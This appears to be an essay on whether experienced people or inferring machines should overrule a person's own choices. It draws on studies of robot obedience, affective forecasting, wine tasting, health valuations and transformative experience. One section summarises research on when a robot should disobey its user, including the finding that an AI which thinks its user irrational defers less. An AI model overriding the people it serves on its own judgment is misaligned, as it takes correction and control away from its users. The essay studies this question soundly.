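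Advice is safer than substitution because the novice can ignore it, but it isn't completely safe. If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the neighbour shares her tastes and the true figure is 0.6, she will follow his advice and get 5.9. She may also be wrong about the village. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, gives only a 0.4 chance that it is sociable. Moving would then be worth 4, and obeying the neighbour with c = 0.58 would be worth 4.9. Given her actual beliefs, she should ignore him, even though obeying would serve her values better on a proper weighing of the evidence. "Her own standards" can mean her values combined with her actual beliefs or with better ones, and arguments for overruling people usually rely on the latter.

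### Should a robot follow orders?

A machine may have no tastes of its own to confuse with the user's, but it still has to find out what the user wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give an early formal account of when a machine should disobey its user. They mention a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

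In the model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot decides each time whether to follow them. Every action has features, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of these. If the robot makes coffee, the features might include the coffee's strength and sweetness. Only the person knows the weights, but both aim to get her as much value as possible. She tends to order what suits her best but sometimes makes mistakes, and large mistakes are less likely than small ones.

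An obedient robot does whatever its user orders. Milli and colleagues compare it with a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour. This second robot estimates the user's preferences from all her orders so far, then does whatever is best according to that estimate. If she has ordered unsweetened coffee forty times and today asks for six sugars, it may conclude that she made a mistake.

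They prove that if the robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot. It does better in the long run unless she always gives the best order. The reasoning resembles Good's. The robot could simply follow the order, so treating it as evidence can't lower the expected result. Over time, the robot's estimates improve and it obeys less, until it follows an order only when that order is best. It eventually gains more from people who make more mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

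The person in this model already knows what she values and only makes mistakes in asking for it, so she isn't a novice in the way that Plato's money-maker or the woman in the city is. The robot has no experience that she lacks, and everything it knows about her preferences comes from her. So the theorem supports correcting someone's slips in light of her other choices, but not overruling her because she would want something different if she had lived on a farm. It also doesn't support the constitutive claim, because her weights determine which action is best and the robot can be wrong about them.

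The advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong model of what the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions, and varied which features their models included. Robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models obeyed more than they needed to but still outperformed a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. For example, if you order iced coffee on hot days but your robot's model leaves out temperature, it can't explain the order by anything it thinks you care about, so it brings you the usual hot coffee. The robot may know a great deal about the options and still rank them wrongly for you.

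Getting the person's error rate wrong can matter less. One version of the robot looks for the weights that make her orders most likely, and it takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes. The version that is best in theory starts with expectations about what people want and balances her orders against them. A wrong error rate can upset that balance, which makes this version more fragile.

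Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders without question, while checking whether it would have followed each one if it had heard no others. With a complete model, it nearly always would have, because almost any single order is the best choice under some set of weights. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

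Later work has studied the question with different models. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) takes a related problem, in which an AI decides whether to let a person switch it off, and extends it to situations that can be observed only in part. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot can act, leave the decision to the person or do nothing, and it has less reason to defer if it considers the person irrational. This is worrying in light of the 2017 simulations, because a robot that doesn't know about something you care about will mistake your sensible orders for irrational ones and defer less when it should defer more.

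Other researchers are studying when and how a robot should refuse an instruction. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) sets out five steps for overriding an instruction, including a check on whether the plan fits the wider objectives, and argues that a machine's freedom to disobey should match its level of autonomy. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites Milli and colleagues and presents a benchmark for robots that refuse orders.

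The 2017 model also assumes one person with a complete and settled set of weights. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) argues that literal obedience can be unsafe partly because real preferences may be incomplete, may conflict or may be spread across institutions. This is a conceptual argument, not a theorem, but the problem it describes affects the inferring robot as much as the obedient one. If the woman hasn't decided how much company matters to her compared with quiet, a robot could study all her past choices and still not learn how she ranks the farm.

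## Do experienced people judge better for a novice than the novice does?

In the calculations about the neighbour, the woman knew how much she would enjoy a sociable village or a lonely one, and only had to find out which kind it was. But she could also be wrong about what she would enjoy, like the person who orders a cheeseburger and then doesn't want it. If such mistakes are common, an experienced person doesn't have to be very good at judging for her to judge better than she does.

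### How people misjudge their own reactions

According to the Happier Lives Institute, we predict very accurately whether something will make us feel good or bad, but we overestimate how strongly we will feel, even about something as ordinary as our team winning a match. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) write in *Affective Forecasting* that we overestimate our feelings because we forget how much of our attention other things will take up, and because we don't foresee how quickly we will make sense of what has happened and recover, especially when it is bad.

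People who misjudge only how good or bad something will be can still make the wrong choice. Suppose the woman expects loneliness on the farm to lower her happiness by 8 units and commuting in the city to lower it by 5, so she stays in the city. If loneliness would really lower it by 3 and commuting by 4, she was right that both are unpleasant but wrong about which is worse.

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied the effect of being able to change a choice afterwards, which people seldom think about. They taught a photography course to Harvard students, who each took twelve pictures that meant something to them and made large prints of two. An experimenter then asked each student to give one print away. She told some students that the print was going to England at once and their choice was final, and others that they had a few days to swap. Thirty students predicted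 how they would feel about the two prints four days later. Another 25 reported how they actually felt, after about three days and again after about eleven.

Students who couldn't swap their print grew fonder of it than students who could, though the forecasters had expected the chance to swap to make no difference. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred. It was much the same at eleven days, long after the deadline for swapping, though the statistical evidence was a little weaker. Gilbert and Ebert think that people look for the good points of whatever they can't change. For example, an owner who can't return a little sports car tells himself that it feels like a space capsule, while one who still can keeps noticing how cramped it is.

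The students knew before they chose whether they could swap, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. A second experiment removed this problem. Sixty students ranked nine art posters, chose between copies of their third and fourth favourites, and only then learned whether they could exchange their choice. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange it had moved it up their ranking by about 0.7 of a place on average, while those who were allowed to exchange it had hardly moved it. Gilbert and Ebert then described this experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About two thirds chose the version that allowed exchanges, although people in that version ended up less satisfied.

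The studies used small samples of Harvard undergraduates choosing prints and posters. Gilbert and Ebert accept that an escape clause is worth having when you know little about a job or a marriage partner in advance, and that people may enjoy having the option for its own sake. Still, most of these students wanted an arrangement that made people like their posters less, and they didn't predict this effect.

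The people with experience didn't see the drawback of being able to swap either. When the researchers told the photography students about the other group, students in both groups were equally content with their own arrangement. A student couldn't have warned a newcomer against insisting on the right to swap, because she had lived through only one version and felt fine about it. The researchers discovered the drawback by comparing the two groups. Mill had good reason to demand judges who know both options, but few people live through the same choice twice with one detail changed.

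### Asking someone who has just done it

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested whether another person's reaction to an experience predicts yours better than your own forecast does. Undergraduate women each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. As Time describes it, some of the women first saw his photograph and a short profile listing his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy hers. The women who saw only the rating predicted more accurately. The result was the same when people predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them.

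The samples were 25 for the speed date and 88 for the peer evaluation, which is little evidence for a general rule about happiness. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) applies the finding to cruises, saying that readers who ask a stranger who has just left the ship will be 30 to 60 per cent more likely to predict their own enjoyment accurately. The experiments did not test cruises, and people may differ much more about an eight-day cruise than about five minutes with the same man.

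The result makes sense given the source of error in each method. Another woman's rating misleads you to the extent that her tastes differ from yours, and your own forecast does so to the extent that you can't tell from a description how something will feel. If two women typically differ by 15 points about the same man, and a woman with a photograph and a profile typically misjudges her own reaction by 25 points, the other woman's rating is the better guide.

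Asking the neighbour what the village is like, rather than what to do, is best when the woman can accurately predict from a description how much she would enjoy living there. The speed daters had a description and couldn't predict their own enjoyment very well. If the woman is no better at it, she might learn more by asking people like her how much they enjoy living there.

The other woman in the experiment wasn't an expert and didn't advise anybody. She only reported how much she had liked spending five minutes with the man, and the novice used that report to make her own prediction. So the study supports listening to people with experience, but not letting them choose for the novice. It also suggests that novices won't listen as much as they should, because the participants and a separate group of judges believed that people would predict better from information about the event than from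 someone else's reaction to it.

### When the judge has been trained

An expert usually has far more experience than a speed dater, but that experience may have changed what the expert likes. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) collected 6,175 ratings of 523 wines from 506 tasters at 17 tastings in the United States. The wines cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle, and neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which or what it cost. The tasters rated each wine as bad (1), okay (2), good (3) or great (4). About 12 per cent of them had some training, such as a sommelier course.

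Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Trained tasters seemed to like them slightly more. If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the researchers' equation predicts that untrained people will rate it about four points lower on a 100-point scale and trained people about seven points higher. On the original scale, the equation gives these averages:

| Price of the bottle | Untrained tasters | Trained tasters |
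|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $50 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

The average rating is a little above "okay" for both groups at every price, and price explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. The upward slope for trained tasters is also uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The difference between the two groups is better supported. It held when the researchers allowed for some people rating more generously than others, and it grew when they left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the sample. The remaining wines cost only $6 to $15, so the predictions for $50 and $100 bottles depend on relatively few wines.

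Price is also an indirect measure of what experts admire. Goldstein and colleagues mention a more direct test, in which a researcher named Weil compared wine from a vintage that a famous critic had praised with wine from one he had panned. Weil gave people three glasses, two of them filled from the same bottle. Only 41 per cent of the tasters picked out the odd glass, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Those who could tell the vintages apart were about as likely to prefer the panned one as the praised one.

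This is a good reason for someone who will never take a wine course to ignore the sommelier and buy the cheaper bottle. Like the neighbour who loves solitude, the sommelier may know the options well and still rank them differently than that person would.

Two things could change this advice. Blind tasting removes the pleasure of knowing that a wine is expensive, and Goldstein and colleagues cite experiments in which people enjoyed the same wine more when they thought it cost more. So a host may please his guests with an expensive wine if he leaves the price tag on. And a novice who plans to take the course might like to know whether it will change what she enjoys. The tastings can't show this because, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, training may give people new tastes, or people born with unusual palates may be the ones who sign up for training.

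### Whose valuation of illness should count?

Unlike wine drinkers, who can stay untrained all their lives, people who lose the use of their legs soon have plenty of experience of it. Health agencies need to know how bad such conditions are to decide which treatments to pay for. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which economists calculate by multiplying the number of years people spend in each state of health by the value of that state. Full health has a value of 1, death has a value of 0, and other states usually fall in between. In a doctoral thesis on these measurements, Versteegh explains a common way to get the values, called the time trade-off. If you would consider ten years with low back pain as good as nine years in full health, then low back pain has a value of 0.9 for you. Patients and healthy people may give different answers, so somebody has to decide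 whom to ask.

*Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2010) combined 30 studies in which both patients and other people valued health states. The others were mostly members of the public, with some professionals and proxies. Patients gave higher values, by about a fifth of a standard deviation overall. The table shows the differences on the scale from 0 to 1.

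| How researchers asked | Number of estimates | How much higher patients' values were |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, all estimates | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing a described state | 22 | 0.02 |
| Marking a point on a line | 22 | 0.04 |
| Choosing what risk to take for a cure | 24 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Patients and other people give a state of health nearly the same value when they read the same description of it. The gap is large when patients instead value their own current health, so that a state others value at 0.5 would get 0.74 from patients. This may be because a description such as "some problems with walking" leaves out most of what fills a patient's day. Peeters and Stiggelbout suggest another explanation, that people value a state of health more once it is theirs, as they do with possessions.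 However, the large gap comes from only three estimates, and they decline to draw practical conclusions from it.

Other research doesn't fully agree. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) found no reliable gap in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, but Peeters and Stiggelbout think this analysis may have gone wrong by including several results from the same people. Jonker, Attema and colleagues (2016) found a difference even within the general public in *Are Health State Valuations from the General Public Biased?*. People whose own health was at least as bad as the health state they were valuing thought the state reduced the value of life by about 30 per cent less than others did. Versteegh also cites studies in which patients gave lower values than the public.

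The case for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argue that other people's forecasts go wrong because they underestimate adaptation, or getting used to changed circumstances, and because anything seems more important while you are thinking about it. A healthy woman asked how bad it would be to use a wheelchair thinks about the wheelchair, while a man who has used one for ten years spends much of his day thinking about his job and his children. Dolan, in *Thinking about it*, notes that people are often willing to give up many years of life to avoid conditions that patients seem largely to get used to. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, conclude that people's preferences between states are unlikely to be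 a good guide to what living in them is like, and want economists to measure the experience more directly.

Patients don't have perfect knowledge either. Versteegh points out that in a time trade-off they have to compare their condition with full health, which they may not have known for years. They have to imagine being healthy, much as healthy people have to imagine being ill. A recently recovered patient would come closest to Mill's competent judge, but permanent conditions have no recovered patients to ask.

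Adaptation can also be a reason not to rely on patients' answers. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) found 82 articles that argued for one side or the other, and both sides appealed to adaptation. A paralysed cyclist may take up wheelchair aerobics, and people get better at using the abilities they still have. A healthy person who overlooks this is mistaken about what the cyclist's life contains. But people may also keep themselves happy by wanting only what they can still get. Versteegh quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who holds that a person should not lose his claim to compensation because he has learned to smile courageously at adversity.

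The choice affects how much treatment patients get. Suppose, as Versteegh does, that the public gives a condition a value of 0.4, while patients who have got used to it give it 0.6. A complete cure is then worth 0.6 QALYs a year by the public's values but only 0.4 by the patients'. If the agency uses the patients' values, their adaptation makes the cure look like poorer value for money. This is one of the most influential arguments for asking the public.

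But the public's lower rating of these patients' condition can also make treatment look less worthwhile. A drug that gives them ten more years in the same condition is worth 4 QALYs by the public's values and 6 by the patients' own. In a third example, a treatment gets people out of a hospital bed and into a wheelchair. The public rates life in the bed at 0.3 and in the wheelchair at 0.6, a gain of 0.3. Patients adapt better to the wheelchair than to the bed, and their ratings rise from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain of 0.4. Using the public's values therefore protects patients in some cases and harms them in others.

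Defenders of using the public's values also say that the public pays, and that people choose insurance before they know which illnesses they will get. These seem better reasons to let the public decide how much to spend than to rely on its guesses about what illness is like. Versteegh replies that citizens choosing a health plan in advance might well want it to use the values of people who have had the illnesses.

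Agencies disagree. As Helgesson and colleagues reported in 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for England and Wales, recommends the public's values. The agency that decides on drug subsidies in Sweden prefers the values of people who have the condition. Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, suggest that guidelines could require calculations with both sets of values. This would show how much the choice affects the result, though it wouldn't tell an agency what to do when the results differ. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* defends a compromise in which the public may set the values only once it clearly understands how patients adapt.

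### Does informing people change what they choose?

That compromise assumes people will use the information. The best evidence on this comes from trials of patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites that set out the benefits and harms of each option and help patients work out what matters to them. In the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Stacey and colleagues combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than patients given usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.

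Across 21 of the trials, they were also 75 per cent more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their own values. This is close to what an informed preference is supposed to be, but the measure slightly overstates the aids' benefit. A patient who wants to avoid surgery and declines it usually counts as a success only if she knows the facts, so reading the leaflet can make her a success even if she would have declined anyway. Some of the improvement therefore reflects better knowledge rather than different decisions.

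The aids didn't change how much people regretted their decisions. Usual care may have led to equally good choices, or people may come to terms with whatever they chose, like the students who couldn't swap their prints. In the second case, lack of regret is poor evidence that someone chose well.

Nobody can run a trial that fully informs an electorate, so political scientists have estimated the result instead. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels studied six American presidential elections. He used surveys that recorded how people voted, their age, income, religion and similar traits, and how well informed the interviewer thought they were. A simplified version of his model is:

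P(vote) = F[(1 − k) × U(x) + k × I(x)]

Here x stands for a voter's traits and k for how informed the voter is, from 0 to 1. U(x) is the model's score for a completely uninformed person with those traits, I(x) is its score for a fully informed one, and F converts the combined score into a probability. Bartels estimated U and I from the survey and then set k to 1 for everybody. If 70 per cent of well-informed retired farmers vote for the challenger but only 50 per cent of poorly informed ones do, the calculation assigns every retired farmer a 70 per cent chance of voting for the challenger.

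He found that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did about five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Scott Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), applied a similar method to policy opinions, but measured knowledge with factual tests instead of interviewers' impressions. He found that better information would shift the balance of opinion on many issues and sometimes change which side had the majority.

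These results show how informed people with certain traits vote, but not necessarily how the others would vote if they learned more. Perhaps the well-informed farmers grew up in families that argued about politics at dinner, which gave them both their knowledge and their views. Teaching the other farmers every fact in the survey wouldn't give them that childhood. Researchers can add upbringing to the model if they have measured it, but there will always be something they haven't measured. Some people may also follow politics because they already have strong opinions. The same doubt applies to the opera-goers who lasted ten years, since they may have liked opera from the first night.

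One way to test whether ignorance distorts what people want is to give facts to people chosen at random. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens used facts such as the direction of the crime rate and the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. The facts changed people's opinions, which supports the idea that ignorance does distort them. But they had the greatest effect on people who already knew most about politics in general. So the best-informed people in a survey may themselves lack facts that would change their minds, and a model that copies their opinions copies those gaps too. The gaps matter more when such models are put to more ambitious uses. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (2022), by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, proposes passing real votes through such a model to find out what the public would have preferred if informed.

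### Where the experienced judge did better

Only the speed-dating and peer-evaluation studies directly compared a novice's own forecast with a prediction made from someone else's experience. The prediction from the other person's experience was more accurate, but the conditions were very favourable. Both people were students who experienced the same event within a short time of each other, and one honestly reported how much she had enjoyed it. The wine tasters also tried the same wines, but training was associated with different tastes, and experts were poor guides for people without it. Similarity to the novice can therefore matter more than the amount of experience.

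An experienced person should be compared with the person you will be when you live with the result, who may no longer be a novice. You will still be a novice when you drink tonight's wine, but you won't stay one if you are facing a permanent disability. People who have lived with that disability for years may therefore tell you more about your future than your healthy friends can. Studies of illness support this only indirectly, because they mostly compare patients with different people who are well. A stronger test would ask healthy people to predict life with an illness, then question the same people after they fell ill.

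Whom the woman in the city should ask depends on how long she means to stay. If she wants to spend two weeks on a farm, she should talk to somebody from the city who has just done that. If she wants to move for good, she should talk to people who were like her when they arrived and have lived there for several years. She should also find some who arrived when they did but have since gone back to the city, because she won't meet them in the village.

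## Does experience correct what a person wanted, or replace it?

A longtime resident of the village may have learned what farm life is like, or living there may have changed her tastes. If her tastes changed, she may be praising a life that suits only the person she has become.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued about a smaller version of this problem with a commenter called jimmy under a 2023 post. The post sketches a way to make a brain-like AI care about human flourishing, and Byrnes still lists plans of this type in *My AGI safety research* (2025) as one of his two rough ideas for aligning such systems. He and jimmy argued about a child whose parents let him eat as many sweets as he likes. The child gorges himself, feels sick and stops wanting so many.

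Byrnes thinks the child knew what he wanted before he overate, and that his preference then changed. On his account, ideas attract or repel us because the brain has learned to attach a value to them. Sweets have been rewarding in the past, so the idea of eating lots of them appeals to the child. When he overeats, a built-in circuit in the brainstem sends a negative signal, the learned value falls, and the idea starts to put him off.

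jimmy thinks that the desire for sweets had a purpose the child didn't know about. Small children don't want sweets as a means to anything, as far as they can tell. But once they have made themselves sick, their tastes move towards food that is good for them, which suggests to him that the desire was serving their health all along. Byrnes summed this up as the claim that the child had been wrong about his own preferences. jimmy called the summary a fair caricature but wouldn't accept it: "'Wrong' isn't really right." He preferred "ill-considered", a word Byrnes had used earlier, and said that the two accounts weren't rivals. He agreed with Byrnes about the brain and was adding a claim about what the desire was for.

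The evidence for that addition is thin. Evolution may well have given us the brainstem circuit because it kept our ancestors healthy, but that doesn't mean the child wanted to be healthy. In a better example from jimmy, a man buys a delicious burrito from a dodgy stand and spends the next four hours in the bathroom. He acted on "false advertising", because he imagined eating the burrito but not the four hours that followed. The child could likewise have been right that the sweets would taste good and wrong about how he would feel afterwards. If he would have been put off by knowing exactly how ill he would feel, then feeling sick taught him something that already mattered to him. If he would still have wanted the sweets, then his preference changed when he felt ill.

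Byrnes had a practical reason to focus on what the child wants before he feels sick. An AI will judge its plans by the desires it has when it makes them. If it feels terrible only after wiping out humanity, its regret can't prevent the harm.

### Telling a correction from a replacement

Showing the child the whole afternoon in advance tests whether his earlier self would accept the later preference as a correction. The test is useful but can go wrong in both directions. jimmy discusses someone who wants to protect the moon but thinks it is a paper circle on his ceiling. Telling him that it is really a huge rock in space gives him a much harder job. By his present standards, listening leaves him worse off, so he may reject a sound correction. A person may also accept a change that corrects nothing, as in an example from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). Giang values seriousness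 and thinks joking wastes time, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he expects that his friend Gail's company would change him. He would welcome the change, although Gail wouldn't be correcting any mistake about what he values now.

Another useful question is whether the change depends on learning a fact. Suppose the child had caught a stomach bug at school and would have been sick that afternoon even without eating any sweets. If he would still have gone off sweets, and would find them revolting even after a doctor explained about the bug, then he didn't stop wanting them because he learned what they do. This matters because the theorem that free information can't be expected to make a choice worse assumes that the person's values stay the same.

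Another check is to ask whether an equally strong experience could have produced the opposite preference while the facts about the options stayed the same. If so, the preference may reflect the experience more than the options. Ordinary learning can also go either way. Two women who visit the same farm, one in a sunny week and the other in a gloomy week, may reach opposite conclusions about it. But each could improve her opinion by learning what the farm is like during the rest of the year, whereas more information might never reconcile two people who had taken pills that altered their minds in opposite ways.

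The table applies these tests to the child and to four other changes.

| Change | Would the earlier self accept it as a correction? | Does it depend on learning a fact? | Could a reversed experience have produced the opposite preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child goes off sweets after a binge | Yes, if he wanted a pleasant afternoon | Yes, unless a stomach bug would have had the same effect | Not easily, because too many sweets would still make him ill |
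| A boy who hates olives grows up to love them | Not as a correction, though he needn't object | Only slightly | Often, with a different upbringing |
| A person becomes addicted to a drug | Usually not | Partly, since he learns how the drug feels | Yes, if something had made the drug unpleasant |
| A person becomes a parent | Some people would | Partly | To a large extent |
| A pill makes someone approve of murder | No | No | Yes, with a different pill |

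Most acquired tastes harmlessly replace earlier ones. A man who loves olives needn't think he was mistaken at ten, because they tasted horrible to him then. He can tell a ten-year-old that she may come to like them, but this prediction doesn't mean that she secretly wants one now.

Addiction shows that more experience doesn't always make someone a better judge. An addict knows the drug far better than a person who has never tried it, and wants it far more. Byrnes has heard that occasional tobacco helps people concentrate, but he won't use it in case he gets addicted. jimmy replies that further experience can undo the damage. He once found an opioid so tempting that he was afraid to try it again, but the idea later stopped appealing to him. People learn that a drug feels good before they learn that chasing the feeling leads to ruin, and the danger is getting stuck in between. But many people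 do get stuck, and Harsanyi's smoker Jack kept smoking after he had decided to quit. A recovered addict is a better adviser, partly because he can explain how the drug harmed things that a novice already cares about, such as health, money and friendships.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an encyclopedia-style entry on Yudkowsky's idea, describes a pill that would make you think it right to murder 12-year-olds. Its effect on your beliefs is no reason to take it, because it wouldn't make the murders right, just as a pill that changed how many apples you thought were on a table wouldn't change the number of apples. On this view, what is right for you depends on how your current outlook would develop under Yudkowsky's extrapolation. The person you would be after taking the pill isn't a further stage of that development, and would want to do something other than what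 is right.

This works only if we can separate development from tampering. Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from things that "merely change our minds", such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the viewer's brain. The person's own standards for a good argument are supposed to determine which is which. Those standards give you a reason not to take the pill tomorrow, but they are less help to a man who took it yesterday. The pill gave him his present outlook, so his judgement will develop from there unless something in that outlook still leads him back. A harsh upbringing could have a similar effect, and nobody chooses their upbringing by standards they held before it.

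Parenthood is harder to classify than any of these. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He would dislike having less time for his friends, but he has seen friends who became parents start to value time with their child more than time with their friends. Part of this change may be discovery, since they now know what looking after a child is like.

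Another of his examples suggests that much of it isn't. Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, and she would much rather wait. But if she doesn't, she will probably love the child she has so much that she prefers having that child to having any other. If she waits, she will feel the same about the healthy child. Both preferences would be sincere, and both would come from her bond with whichever child had been born. Neither would show that she had been wrong to want a child without the risk.

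### Choosing what you can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that choices like parenthood challenge the idea of choosing by expected value. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having an experience of that kind, and personally transformative if it substantially changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are.

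Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit from Southeast Asia, is usually only epistemically transformative. Some people love it and others find it repulsive. One description compares it to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer, but Paul thinks no description can tell you what it will taste like to you. Suppose you can have durian or pineapple for breakfast, and you know you like pineapple. To choose by expected value, you have to put a number on each outcome. You can do this for the pineapple, but Paul holds that the value of tasting durian isn't defined for you, so you can't say which taste you prefer.

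Some experiences can change what people care about as well as what they know. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they say it is the best thing that ever happened to them, but that a human can't understand what it's like. Paul thinks some real decisions have the same structure. A man who was born deaf and has built his life around the Deaf community can't know what hearing will be like before he gets a cochlear implant. Somebody considering a first child can imagine holding a baby, but the attachment to one particular child matters most, and that child doesn't exist yet.

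The vampires fit Mill's requirements for a competent judge well. They have lived both lives, and they agree completely about which is better. But you would expect the same agreement if becoming a vampire simply made people approve of being vampires.

One reply is that testimony can tell you enough. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, points out that you can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, even if you never have been. You might conceivably find it ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. If general knowledge about pain is good enough here, she asks, why isn't general knowledge about children good enough for a prospective parent? We lack only what she calls exact phenomenal information, the precise feel of the experience. We often know roughly how it will feel, and other things matter too, such as whether we can afford a child.

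You can also include an unknown value in a calculation as a range of possibilities. Suppose pineapple is worth 5 to you, and durian would be worth 10 if you loved it and −2 if you disliked it. If 40% of people similar to you love durian and the rest dislike it, its expected value to you is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8. Pineapple is therefore the better choice, even though you can't imagine the taste of durian.

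Paul accepts that research of this sort is useful, but thinks that relying on it leads to a kind of self-alienation. She describes someone who loves her life without children and thinks of herself as a child-free person. All the evidence indicates that if she had a child, she would come to find parenthood far better than her present life. If she simply maximises expected value, she should trust the evidence over her own feelings and replace her current self with one that disagrees with it. Friedman doubts that wanting a child because of data is alienating, as long as the desire is really the person's own.

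That is a good answer for someone who wants a child because of the data. But the woman in Paul's example still doesn't want one. She can believe everything parents tell her about how happy she would be and still ask why the preferences she would have as a parent should overrule the ones she has now. Better testimony would remove her ignorance without answering that question.

In *Transformative Experience*, Paul's solution is to choose on the basis of discovery. You ask whether you want to find out what being a parent is like and who you would become, rather than how much you would enjoy it. This suits someone who is curious about a new life, and it does not require them to predict how that life will feel. But a shark attack would also teach you something you could not learn any other way. To explain why you would rather not discover that, you need some idea of how bad the experience would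 be, which means relying on forecasts and testimony again.

### Giving every self a vote

Pettigrew offers a way to combine the preferences you have with the ones you might come to have. He compares a person to an institution, such as a university, whose members change over time. Your present self makes the decision, but on behalf of all your selves. It should therefore give each option a weighted average of the values that your past, present and future selves would place on it:

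V(option) = w₁ × past value + w₂ × present value + w₃ × future value

The weights add up to 1, and the future value is the value you would place on the option after choosing it. If you don't know what you will come to value, you use the expected value of this weighted average.

For example, Aneri has to choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She likes having some freedom in her work, so at present the police job is worth 2 to her and the conservation job 6. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and the job will be worth 18 to her. With equal weights on the three selves, the police job scores (2 + 2 + 18) / 3, or about 7.3, and she should take it. With a weight of 0.2 on her future self, it scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2, and she should choose conservation. The two jobs tie when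 the weight on her future self is 0.25.

The answer therefore depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks that a self should generally count for more if it is closely connected to your present self, for instance through shared memories or similar values. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise not to cancel it even if he later begs her to. He grows conservative with age and begs her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, although the older man has decades more experience.

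Giving distant selves less weight also limits how much people can gain by adapting their preferences. If all selves counted equally, someone living under an oppressive government might do better to learn to love it than to fight for modest improvements. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous in some cases, and considers giving no weight to a self that has come to value oppression.

Discounting by distance treats a self whose values changed because something corrupted it the same as one that learned from experience that something it used to despise was worth having. So the more a person had to learn about what was worth wanting, the less weight their wiser self gets. The weights also make sense only if 18 for one self and 6 for another are amounts on the same scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether we can compare selves in this way.

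### When each choice recommends the other

Parents often justify overruling a child by saying that she will thank them later, and jimmy reasons this way about his daughter. He lets her eat whatever she wants on Sundays because he expects that she will later be glad she could learn from her mistakes, but he would stop her from playing in a busy street. The street is an easy case because she presumably already doesn't want to be hit by a car.

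When a choice shapes the chooser's preferences, being glad afterwards proves much less. Deborah would be glad to have had whichever child she had. Pettigrew objects that reasoning from this future gladness leaves out what she wants now and makes the wrong comparison. Suppose a restaurant offers two menus, each starting with a pill. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, but you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet whichever menu you pick, but you should still choose the first, because you will love what you eat. On Pettigrew's view, how much you will value what you get matters, rather than whether you will prefer it to what you gave up.

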